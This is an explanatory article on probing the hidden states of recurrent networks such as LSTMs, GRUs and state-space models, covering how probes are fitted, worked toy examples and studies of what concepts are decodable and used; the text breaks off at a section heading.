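# Probing the hidden states of recurrent networks: which concepts can be decoded, from how few neurons, and whether the network uses them

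## Recurrent states, probes, and three questions about a concept

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and stores information about earlier elements in a fixed-size vector of numbers, its state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the new input. After the network has been trained on text, speech or a game, its state may contain a lot of information that nobody deliberately put there, such as the length of the current line so far, whether a quotation is still open, or whether the subject of the sentence was singular. Researchers usually test for this information by probing. They freeze the trained network, record its states as it runs, and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the concept of interest from the recorded states.

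### The recurrent state

Next-symbol prediction is the simplest setting. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks on the text of *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters drawn from a set of 87. The network takes each character as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, updates its state, and uses a weight matrix to turn the state into 87 scores, one for each character that might come next. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the network gave to the character that followed. Nothing in the data labels words, quotations or line lengths, but training can push the state towards encoding them where tracking them improves the prediction.

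In the simplest design the new state is hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b). Here xₜ is the input, W, U and b are learned weights that stay the same at every step, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Such networks train badly on long sequences, because the error signal that travels back through the steps tends to vanish or explode. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to ease this. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell state c and a hidden state h. For each neuron (each coordinate of the vectors) it computes three gates and a candidate value from the current input and the previous hidden state:

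i, f, o = σ(W[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]), with separate weights for each gate

g = tanh(W[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]), with weights of its own

cₜ = f ∘ cₜ₋₁ + i ∘ g

hₜ = o ∘ tanh(cₜ)

The logistic function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, so a value of 1 keeps all of it. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate g is added. The output gate o sets how much of the cell value appears in h, which the next layer and the prediction use. When f stays at 1 and i stays at 0, a cell keeps its value for any number of steps. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells in their trained networks whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and none whose forget gate stayed near zero throughout. When the output gate is low, h can lack information that c still holds, which is one reason to record both.

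The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only one state vector, hₜ. Its update gate z blends the old state with a candidate h̃ₜ, hₜ = z ∘ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) ∘ h̃ₜ, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

State-space models such as Mamba make the update linear in the state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the Mamba-2 update as hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ. The factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old state. All four coefficients depend only on the current input, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. The two designs are still closely related. *Mamba* (2023) proves that in a one-dimensional special case the recurrence becomes hₜ = (1 − g)hₜ₋₁ + gxₜ, where the gate g is a logistic function of the input. Because αₜ can only shrink the old state, many such models fail to track even whether a string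 of bits contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-3 therefore adds an input-dependent rotation, which *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes as letting the state change direction as well as shrink. Some large hybrid language models now combine recurrent layers of this general kind with the attention layers of transformers, so the questions that researchers first asked about LSTMs are still relevant.

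All these designs share a bottleneck. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) points out that the output of such a model depends on the past only through the state. The state must therefore contain whatever the network retains of the sequence so far. For an LSTM with several layers, the state includes both vectors of every layer.

### Fitting a probe

Karpathy and colleagues inspected cells by eye, colouring the text by the value of one cell at a time. They found a cell whose value decayed steadily from each line break to the next, and others that switched on inside quotation marks. Probing with classifiers took its present form between 2015 and 2018. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the earliest studies were by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict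 grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a recurrent translation network, to learn how much syntax it had picked up with no grammar built in. Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for vision networks that year, and Adi and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), tested sentence vectors for length, word content and word order. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), first tried inspection by eye on a GRU of only 15 neurons. They found it suggestive but hard to quantify, and it could not reveal anything that several cells encode together. To address this, they trained "diagnostic classifiers" on the whole state at every time step.

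Belinkov's definition of probing has four parts. The first is a network f, trained on its own task and then frozen, which maps an input x to an internal vector f_l(x). The second is a probing dataset of pairs (x, z), where z is the value of the concept. The third is a classifier g, the probe, which predicts z from f_l(x). The fourth is a performance measure, such as accuracy on examples that g has not seen. The score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as much as on the network, and also on the network's training data. "The state encodes tense" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a particular network, its training data, a probe, a probing dataset and a performance measure.

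For a recurrent network the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the frozen network over a set of sequences and record the state sₜ at every step.
2. Label each step with the value zₜ that the concept has there. For "length so far" the labels are 1, 2, 3 and so on; for the number of the main verb, every step of a sentence gets the same label.
3. Fit the probe. For a yes-or-no concept, logistic regression models the probability of "yes" as σ(w·sₜ + b). For a quantity, ridge regression picks the w and b that minimise Σ(zₜ − w·sₜ − b)² + λ‖w‖², where the penalty λ keeps the weights small when neurons are many and correlated.
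4. Score the probe on held-out sequences. Whole sequences have to be held out, since neighbouring states of one sequence are often nearly alike, and the score needs a baseline beside it, such as always guessing the commonest label.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, show how much depends on the choices made in these steps. They took a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 neurons per layer and asked where it stores the number (singular or plural) that the verb must match. They recorded h, c and the three gates in both layers at every word of 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then labelled each vector with the verb's number and trained ten probes, one for each component in each layer.

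The layer affected probe scores most. On sentences where the language model itself preferred the right verb form, probes of the second layer averaged 0.90 on h and 0.91 on c, against 0.74 and 0.76 in the first layer. Guessing would score 0.5, and the difference between h and c was small. The time step also mattered. When the team trained a separate probe at each step and tested it at all the others, the probes from the subject and from the verb transferred poorly, while those from the words in between worked well on one another's steps. They concluded that the LSTM stores grammatical number in at least two forms, one around the subject and one for carrying it across the words between subject and verb. A single probe fitted to all steps can miss this, and its low score in mid-sentence would make it look as if the LSTM had lost the information.

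If a concept applies to a whole sentence, the researcher also has to choose one vector to represent the sentence, commonly the last hidden state or the average of all the states. Averaging dilutes information that appears at only one or two steps, and the last state lacks anything the network has discarded by then.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the neurons and, if the concept is a category, applies a threshold to it. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear probe because they thought a probe should read out information and not do complex computation of its own. Others have used more powerful classifiers. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, used probes with two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 neurons. A reasonable argument for powerful probes starts from the mutual information between a concept z and a state s, I(z; s) = H(z) − H(z | s), which is the drop in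 uncertainty about z when s is known. No probe's expected cross-entropy can fall below H(z | s), so H(z) minus that cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, which Belinkov attributes to Pimentel and colleagues, the most complex probe is the right one.

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard a concept is to decode. The raw input contains at least as much information about any concept as a state computed from it, so a strong enough probe could score well from the characters alone. "Decodable" therefore means little without a specified kind of probe, so *Conditional probing* (2021) includes the family of permitted probes in the definition. A linear probe is the sensible default for a claim about the network, but even a linear probe can learn something by itself. Researchers measure this with control tasks that have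 random labels.

### A state of two neurons

A made-up network with two neurons is enough to show how the pieces fit. It reads strings of brackets and predicts the next one. Neuron 1 grows by 0.1 at every opening bracket and neuron 2 by 0.1 at every closing one, as two LSTM cells would with their forget and input gates at 1. The network gives a closing bracket a high probability whenever neuron 1 exceeds neuron 2 by more than 0.05, that is, whenever some bracket is still open. On the string (()()) it passes through these states:

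| Step | Symbol | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Depth (brackets open) | Length so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ( | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | ) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | ( | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | ) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | ) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |

A linear probe with weights 10 and −10 gives the depth exactly, on this string and on any other. Weights of 10 and 10 give the length exactly. By the usual test, then, the two concepts are equally well encoded. (A non-linear probe could also find whether the depth is odd, which no single threshold on a weighted sum can separate here and which the network never computes.)

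When the probe is limited to one neuron, a straight line fitted to neuron 2 over these six steps accounts for 92% of the variance in length but only 52% in depth. Neuron 1 does worse on both, so length looks like the better-established concept.

But changing the state shows that the network uses depth, not length, to make its predictions. At step 5 the state is (0.3, 0.2). Adding 0.1 to both neurons raises the decoded length from 5 to 7 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Moving the state to (0.25, 0.25) keeps the decoded length at 5 but lowers the depth to 0, and the network stops predicting a closing bracket. Length is an easily decoded by-product of how the network stores depth.

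### Decodable, concentrated, used

Claims like "the network has a length neuron" tend to conflate three questions about a concept. The first is whether it is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe predicts it from the state better than a stated baseline. The second is how few neurons carry it. The third is whether the network uses it, meaning that changing the information in the state changes the output in the way expected for that concept.

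A probe of the whole state shows only whether a concept can be decoded. As Hupkes and colleagues note, its accuracy will be high whether a single cell counts the words or several cells do so jointly. To learn how concentrated a concept is, one has to restrict the probe to k neurons and measure how much accuracy remains, and choosing those neurons is itself a search problem. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) sort methods by whether they explain single neurons or whole layers. They also repeat the warning that a probe is trained separately from the network, so it may detect a mere correlation that the network never uses. Belinkov judges that early work largely assumed that networks use the information probes find. The only direct way to test this is to intervene on the state while the network runs.

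Philosophers have asked what else must be true for a state to count as *representing* a concept. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three conditions and a test for each. First, the pattern of states must carry information about the property, which a successful probe shows. Second, the system must use that information for its task. Third, it must be possible, at least in principle, for a state to misrepresent the property, for example by standing for "plural" when the subject is singular.

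Harding's test for use relies on probes as a proxy for how the rest of the network decodes the property, which nobody can observe directly. A proper intervention makes every plausible successful probe for the property less certain and leaves probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information. For example, if a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject, a shift to 50% each is evidence that it was using grammatical number, but a shift to "was" is not, however much it worsens the score. In the bracket network, raising neuron 2 alone would not be a proper intervention, because it changes decoded length as well as depth, but the move to (0.25, 0.25) is. The test for misrepresentation is to push the state towards the true label on an input that the model gets wrong and see whether the output improves.

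The third condition is the disputed one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that error in the state and failure in behaviour can each occur without the other. A driver who keeps to the highways does well with a map that is wrong about everything else, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down goes the wrong way. Yetman drops this condition, along with Harding's requirement that representation be tied to one particular task, and instead requires that the information be exploitable and play a causal role in robust behaviour that concerns the feature. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes.

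For recurrent networks, the condition is useful as a diagnostic, whether or not it belongs in a definition. Giulianelli and colleagues found that, on sentences their language model got wrong, probe accuracy fell below chance after an intervening noun of the opposite number. Because the label has only two values, this suggests that the state now carried the wrong number more often than the right one, though they interpreted it as a loss of information. The two explanations call for different repairs, since one involves a wrong value and the other a missing one.

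All of these accounts include both information and use, which correspond to the questions of whether a concept is decodable and whether the network uses it. None of them includes a condition on the number of neurons, so a pattern spread over a whole layer can represent a property as well as a single neuron can. The number matters more for the experimenter, because one neuron is easy to hold fixed while the network runs, whereas a direction through 650 neurons is much harder to change without disturbing whatever else they carry.

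## Small networks trained on tasks with a known solution

When a probe of a language model fails, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the state lacks the concept or the probe cannot read it. Small artificial tasks can resolve this ambiguity. If a network reproduces a string after reading it, its state must have contained the string, so a probe that recovers nothing is inadequate. For many such tasks, the experimenter can also work out what a correct method would have to store at each step and use those values as the probe's labels.

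### Counting letters and steps

In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) studied how translation networks produce output of the right length, starting with a toy task. An LSTM with four neurons reads a string of a's and b's, and a second LSTM starts from the first one's final state and reproduces the string, followed by an end marker. After training on 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters, they recorded the cell state for many strings and could interpret most of it. Neuron 1 holds roughly the negative of the string's length. Neuron 2 holds the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a. Neuron 3 holds the number of a's at the start. Neuron 4 is less clear and correlates with both the length and the surplus of b's over a's.

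The network reads the string a b a b b b backwards, as b b b a b a, and neuron 1 falls by about 1 at each letter until it is near −6. As the network writes its output, neuron 1 rises to about −5 after the first letter, −4 after the second, and reaches zero after the sixth. The probability of the end marker, very low until then, rises sharply and the output stops.

The steps are only approximately 1 (a seven-letter string may leave neuron 1 at −6.99), and any difference in size between the falls and the rises accumulates. On new strings of up to 14 letters, the network sometimes confused an a with a b but never got the length wrong. Given 28 b's, it wrote 27. The accumulated difference could explain the missing letter if writing stops at whichever letter brings neuron 1 closest to zero and each rise is between 2% and 3.5% larger than each fall. The surplus would then be less than half a step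 after 14 letters but more than half a step after 28, so the output would end one letter early.

This error is better evidence of a counter than the correlation with length is, because a drifting counter would produce it and most other ways of stopping would not. Still, Shi and colleagues didn't change neuron 1 to see whether the output length changed too. The result also didn't fully carry over to their 1,000-neuron translation network, where no single neuron tracked length perfectly.

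Counting also appears in a task with a one-word output. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, trained LSTMs to read a sequence of fixed length and then output its middle word. One solution is to count up to the middle, store the word at that position, and keep it by holding the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0. The researchers probed a 100-neuron LSTM that performed the task perfectly on 300-word sequences. A linear regression on the whole cell state predicted the step number with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.998. The two best single neurons, 77 and 61, reached 0.919 and 0.901.

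On a sample input, both neurons rose linearly until the middle word and then dropped to nearly zero. A neuron that rises for 150 steps and stays at zero for the next 150 would have an R² of only about 0.2 over the whole input, so the single-neuron scores presumably describe only the counting phase. The drop suggests that the count serves the task. If the neurons tracked the step number only as a by-product, like the decoded length in the bracket network, there would be no reason for the tracking to stop when the task no longer needs a count.

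Whether an LSTM learned this solution depended on its training text. With 50 neurons, an LSTM trained on words drawn uniformly at random succeeded only up to length 10, and increasing the number of neurons to as many as 800 did not help. One trained on English text succeeded up to length 160, although both were tested on random strings of rare words. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary text offers partial shortcuts, such as guessing frequent words, which lower the error early in training and help the network learn the real task. The experimenter knows what the hidden state must contain only if the network succeeds at the task, so this has to be checked first.

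### Neurons that carry a fact, and facts that move

In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) also switched neurons off. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 neurons each to hold three yes-or-no facts through a delay and then output them. The facts were three sensor readings in one task, and the size, direction and brightness of a block moving past a camera in the other.

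For each fact, the team measured the information that a set of neurons shares with both the input and the output and that the remaining neurons do not contain. They began with all 12 neurons and repeatedly removed the one whose removal reduced this information least, which ranks the neurons without testing all 4,096 subsets. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero in the running network. Accuracy fell more for the fact used in the ranking than for the other two. The facts were still far from cleanly separated, since zeroing a large set of neurons lowered accuracy on all three and many neurons carried more than one fact. The team gives a hypothetical example of a neuron that carries two facts. It takes the values −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, where the sign stands for brightness and the distance from zero stands for size. A linear probe of this neuron decodes brightness perfectly but cannot separate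 large from small.

The team also repeated the measurement at every time step. In LSTMs and GRUs, the information settled after about three steps and then stayed in the same neurons. In plain recurrent networks, it moved from neuron to neuron, mainly when every training sequence had the same delay. When delays varied between one and five steps, the plain networks kept information in place much as the gated ones did. A network trained for one fixed delay can move information between neurons as long as it is where the output layer needs it at the right time. A probe fitted at one step and tested at another would then wrongly suggest that the information had been lost. Giulianelli and colleagues met a weaker form of this problem with grammatical number.

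### Two ways to evaluate an expression

Many tasks have more than one correct method, and the final answers don't show which one a network has learned. Hupkes and colleagues, for example, trained their 15-neuron GRU to evaluate fully bracketed expressions of whole numbers from −10 to 10, one symbol at a time, and considered two methods that it might have learned.

The recursive method works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket it puts the current subtotal and operator on a stack (a list from which the latest entry comes off first) and starts again from zero. At the closing bracket it takes them off the stack and combines them with the bracket's value. The cumulative method keeps a single total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, depending on whether the current mode is plus or minus. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it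 unchanged. An opening bracket saves the mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1, the methods give these targets:

| Step | Symbol | Cumulative total | Mode (cumulative) | Recursive subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | + | 5 |
| 3 | − | 5 | − | 5 |
| 4 | ( | 5 | − | 0 |
| 5 | ( | 5 | − | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | − | 2 |
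| 7 | − | 3 | + | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | + | −1 |
| 9 | ) | 6 | − | −1 |
| 10 | + | 6 | − | −1 |
| 11 | 7 | −1 | − | 6 |
| 12 | ) | −1 | − | −1 |
| 13 | ) | −1 | + | −1 |

At step 8 the recursive method has computed 2 − 3, while the cumulative method has computed 5 − 2 + 3. The two values differ at eight of the 13 steps.

Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear probes to both sets of targets. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in the training set, the decoded values correlated with the cumulative targets at 0.95 and with the recursive ones at 0.52. Some of the 0.52 correlation probably comes from steps at which the two methods give the same value. Because both hypotheses were tested with the same kind of probe, the gap between the correlations is more informative than a high correlation for one of them would be. A probe for the mode had an accuracy of at least 0.98 on expressions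 of up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine.

The match was imperfect. The true cumulative total stays constant between numbers, but the decoded one drifted a little at every step. The probes also did badly on right-branching expressions such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be easy for the written procedure, because every closing bracket comes at the end and no saved mode is ever needed. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on these expressions, so the probes' poor results probably reflect the GRU's state rather than the choice of probe. The authors conclude only that the network's method "roughly approximates" the cumulative one. They did not test whether altering the decoded total changed the final answer.

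### Do states cluster like the states of an automaton?

For some tasks, we know from theory everything the network's hidden state needs to distinguish. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them at each symbol. Two states are enough to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, since every 1 switches the state and every 0 leaves it unchanged. Languages that a finite automaton can recognise are called regular. Researchers who extract automata from trained networks have often assumed that the network's state vectors form clusters, each belonging to one state of the automaton. However, Kolen warned early on that cutting a continuous space into pieces loses information.

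Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, put this clustering hypothesis to a large test. They trained 1,416 networks on 59 regular languages, most of them from random automata with up to 12 states, and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network alongside the correct automaton and labelled every state vector with the automaton's current state. To score a cluster k they used its entropy,

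amb(k) = −Σ p(q|k) log p(q|k),

where p(q|k) is the share of the cluster's vectors that carry the label q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. This "ambiguity" is 0 when all the vectors in a cluster have the same label and 1 when the cluster mixes all labels evenly.

Logistic regression, which uses the labels, separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Clustering without the labels was less reliable. K-means, which fixes the number of clusters in advance, found perfectly unambiguous clusters in 58% of the networks when allowed eight clusters per automaton state. Its average ambiguity was 0.018, but in the worst network it was 0.67. Mean shift scored better, but it produced up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small are nearly always pure. GRUs had the clearest clusters, and plain networks with an unbounded activation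 function had the least clear. In the networks tracked during training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose.

A linear probe can nearly always decode the automaton's state, but the simplest form of the hypothesis, that each state has one cluster, is wrong because networks keep several versions of the same state. The team's hand-built networks show one way this can happen, as they form a separate cluster for every combination of automaton state and input symbol.

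Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, explain where some of the duplicates come from. They trained a plain recurrent network with 100 neurons on the odd-or-even task, using all bit strings up to length 10, and extracted an automaton from it after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which fitted the training data but had no branches for longer strings. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Once every transition led to an existing state, the network was correct at any length, and they tested it on strings of up to 10,000 bits. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output.

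Nothing in the training objective rewards merging directly. It happens because the output depends smoothly on the state. If one string already gives the right output and another string needs the same outputs from there on, moving the second string's state towards the first reduces the error. In van Rossem and Saxe's approximate theory, two states merge only if they agree on all later outputs and

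C < N · G^(n−m).

C is a constant that depends on the architecture, and N is the number of continuations in the training data. G measures how strongly the untrained network shrinks distances between states. The exponent depends on n, the length of the shortest continuation, and m, the length of the shorter of the two strings. Because G is less than 1, a larger m makes the right-hand side larger, so the states of long strings merge readily, while short strings may permanently keep separate states that are harmless duplicates.

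The network's output layer correctly decodes odd or even from the state both before and after the merger, as long as the strings are short. A probe tested on short strings would therefore score well in both phases, and its score would not show whether the network had stored a table of answers or learned a method that works at any length.

Context-free languages, such as properly nested brackets, need more than a finite automaton, because the list of open brackets can grow without limit. A network with a fixed number of neurons and fixed numerical precision has finitely many states, so it can handle such a language only up to some depth. With two kinds of bracket, there are 15 possible lists of open brackets for a maximum depth of three (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and 2,047 for a maximum depth of ten, so looking for a cluster of hidden states for each list soon becomes impractical. The current depth,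 or the kind of bracket that has to close next, is a better target for a probe. LSTMs generalise almost perfectly to new bracket strings of the lengths they were trained on, but less well to longer ones, so here too a good fit on familiar lengths is weak evidence that the network has learned the full rule.

### A sequence stored by magnitude

Most of the probes so far look for a concept along a direction in the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code that such probes miss. They trained GRUs to read a sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 kinds, and then repeat it, with each output fed back as the next input. Networks with 64 neurons repeated 97% of sequences exactly, so the state had to contain the sequence, yet a linear probe recovered it 1% of the time.

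A single number is enough to show how the code works. Let a be +1 and b be −1, and multiply each new token by 0.4 times the factor of the one before it, the ratio that the authors use in a toy model. The string a b b a becomes

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.504.

The number is positive, so the first token is a. Subtracting that token's 1 leaves −0.496, which is negative, so the second token is b. Removing its −0.4 leaves −0.096, so the third is also b, and removing −0.16 leaves 0.064, so the fourth is a. Each removal uncovers the next layer, hence the paper's name for such codes, "onion representations". The method works because all the tokens after a given one add up to less than that token's contribution, so they can't change the sign. With a ratio of 0.4, the tokens after the first contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which stays below 0.67, while the first contributes 1.

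Now try to read the second token with a single threshold. For four-letter strings, the numbers run in this order from lowest to highest:

| First two tokens | Range of the stored number | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| b b | −1.624 to −1.176 | b |
| b a | −0.824 to −0.376 | a |
| a b | 0.376 to 0.824 | b |
| a a | 1.176 to 1.624 | a |

The first token is perfectly decodable, but the second alternates along the line, so the best threshold is right for only three quarters of the strings. For the third token it is right for five eighths, and for the fourth nine sixteenths, which is close to guessing. The later tokens therefore look nearly absent, even though all the information is there.

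The real GRUs spread this code over many neurons and create the shrinking factors by gradually closing their gates over the sequence. Feeding each output back in lets the network subtract it. A probe with a hidden layer, which could in principle represent non-linear codes, also failed on the 64-neuron GRUs, with an accuracy of 0.04. A probe that removed one scaled token at a time reached 0.97. The ordinary probes' low scores were therefore false negatives, which the experimenters could recognise only because the network's correct output proved that it held the information.

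To find out how the networks use the code, the team also edited the final state and checked whether the output changed as intended. In the first edit, they looked for a separate set of directions for each position and replaced the values along those directions with values from another sequence. In the second, they did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the third, they added the difference between the new token and the old one, scaled for the position.

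| Neurons in the GRU | Linear probe | Edit one position's directions | Edit directions of token pairs | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With 256 neurons, a linear probe decodes the sequence well, but edits to one position at a time mostly fail while edits to pairs succeed. The probe's success alone would have wrongly suggested that the network stores each position separately. In the last column, editing by magnitude works even in the largest GRUs, which have separate directions for each position, so a successful edit does not prove that the network relies on that code alone. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it works there because the large networks also close their gates in order, and changing the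 magnitude can imitate this.

GRUs that received no feedback while repeating the sequence served as a control. These networks cannot peel off layers, and with 64 neurons they solved the task using a code that a linear probe read with an accuracy of 0.89. The magnitude code thus depends on how the network produces its output as well as on how few neurons it has.

### From small networks to large ones

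One small network is enough to refute a general rule, such as the rule that information is missing if a flexible probe can't find it, but it can't show how often the rule fails elsewhere. Larger GRUs used a different code from smaller ones, and it is hard to say what that implies for language models, which have far more neurons but also far more to store. Csordás and colleagues think the pressure to compress could produce similar codes in language models, though they did not test this. They also point out that a magnitude code suits reading a sequence back in order but would work poorly for a model that needs to look up arbitrary items.

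A large model can represent even a simple count differently. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that a language model encodes position with a family of features for different positions, which together trace out a curve. These features resemble the "place cells" of mice, neurons that are each active at a particular location. Someone looking for a neuron that rises by 1 at each step, as one does in the copying LSTM, would miss this representation.

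Knowing the correct solution to a task does not guarantee knowing how a network solves it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and influences each symbol. The correct way to infer that state is well known, so the experimenter has exact targets for the probes. Probes of OLMo-2-1B predicted these targets with a high R² in two versions of the task, but replacing the corresponding part of the model's internal activity did not have the expected effect. For recurrent networks in general, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) still describes a full understanding of their dynamics and mechanisms as an open problem. Natural text usually provides no such targets, so the researcher has to choose which concepts to look for.

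## Probes of the whole state in language and speech networks

Researchers who probe networks trained on natural text and speech have mostly taken their concepts from linguistics, where annotated corpora supply the labels. Between 2016 and 2020 they trained probes that could read every neuron in a layer, and decoded concepts ranging from sentence length to the shape of the parse tree. The raw accuracies are hard to compare because the studies used different probes and the number of possible answers varies from two to nearly 2,000. It is more useful to compare each probe's accuracy with that of a probe given simpler input, such as the average of the sentence's word vectors.

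### Length, word order and word content

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi and colleagues probed LSTM autoencoders with 100 to 1,000 neurons. In an autoencoder, one LSTM reads a sentence and another is trained to reproduce it from the first one's final hidden state. The probes, which had one hidden layer, sorted sentences into eight ranges of length with an accuracy of 82% to 87% once the LSTM had enough neurons. Always guessing the most common range would score 20.1%. For word order, the probe received the final state and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. When the LSTM had 1,000 neurons, the probe was right 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

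Probes of averaged word vectors reached 65% on sentence length and 70% on word order, although averaging discards order and seems to discard length. Length is decodable because word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so averaging more of them gives a vector with a smaller norm. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the length score. The order score comes mostly from regularities of English, where some words tend to come before others. A probe given only the two words whose order it had to predict did about 3 points worse than one also given the average. Removing the LSTM's state from a probe's input lowered the order score much more, so the LSTM does store order.

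When the team shuffled the words of each sentence, the autoencoders' states remained about as informative. Shuffling had a larger effect on a GRU encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, lowering its scores from 82.1% to 68.2% on sentence length and from 81.1% to 76.5% on word order. The GRU had apparently specialised in natural sentences, so its scores on ordinary text do not reliably indicate what it would retain of unusual text.

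In the word-content test, the probe predicted whether a given word occurred in the sentence. Its accuracy peaked at 750 neurons and fell at 1,000, although the larger autoencoder reproduced sentences better. Adi and colleagues suspect that a strong decoder can fill in many words by itself, so the state needs to contain less information about them.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, made the task harder by asking which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Their probe identified the right word 91.6% of the time from an average of word vectors, but only 23.3% of the time from the last state of an LSTM autoencoder. Since an autoencoder can't reproduce words it has discarded, the team thought the state might store them in a form that the probe could not easily read, much as the copying GRUs did with their magnitude code. The autoencoder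 may also have reproduced these words badly, because it was trained on parliamentary debates and the test sentences came from books. That mismatch can't fully explain the low score, though, since LSTMs trained to translate the same debates reached 53% to 56%.

### Parts of speech and word forms

Shi, Padhi and Knight had probed a translation network for syntax. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed for information about individual words. They trained LSTM translation networks on transcripts of TED talks, then used a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech from the encoder's state at that word.

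For Arabic-to-English networks, the probe matched 80.3% of hand-annotated part-of-speech tags when the network read whole words and 93.7% when it built each word's vector from its characters. For German the figures were 87.7% and 94.6%. In a harder test, the probe had to predict the full Arabic morphological tag, which combines the part of speech with features such as gender and number and has 1,969 possible values. It scored 67.7% with word input and 81.7% with character input, the latter close to the 84.1% of a dedicated tagger.

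Much of this information comes from the spelling. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew network, character input raised part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from its training data. A word-based network can use only the context for such words. Context also helps, since the states of the first LSTM layer scored higher than the word vectors that entered it.

Probes scored lower on the second layer than on the first, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. When Belinkov and colleagues trained networks on the same Arabic sentences with different translations, Arabic word structure was easiest to decode from the network that translated into English, followed by German and then Hebrew. This order is surprising because Hebrew has a rich morphology similar to that of Arabic and English has little. The team tentatively suggest that translating into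 English is easier, so that network learned better representations overall. But doing a task well doesn't always make parts of speech easier to decode. An Arabic autoencoder reproduced its input almost perfectly, and probes for parts of speech still scored lower on it than on the translation networks.

### Properties of whole sentences

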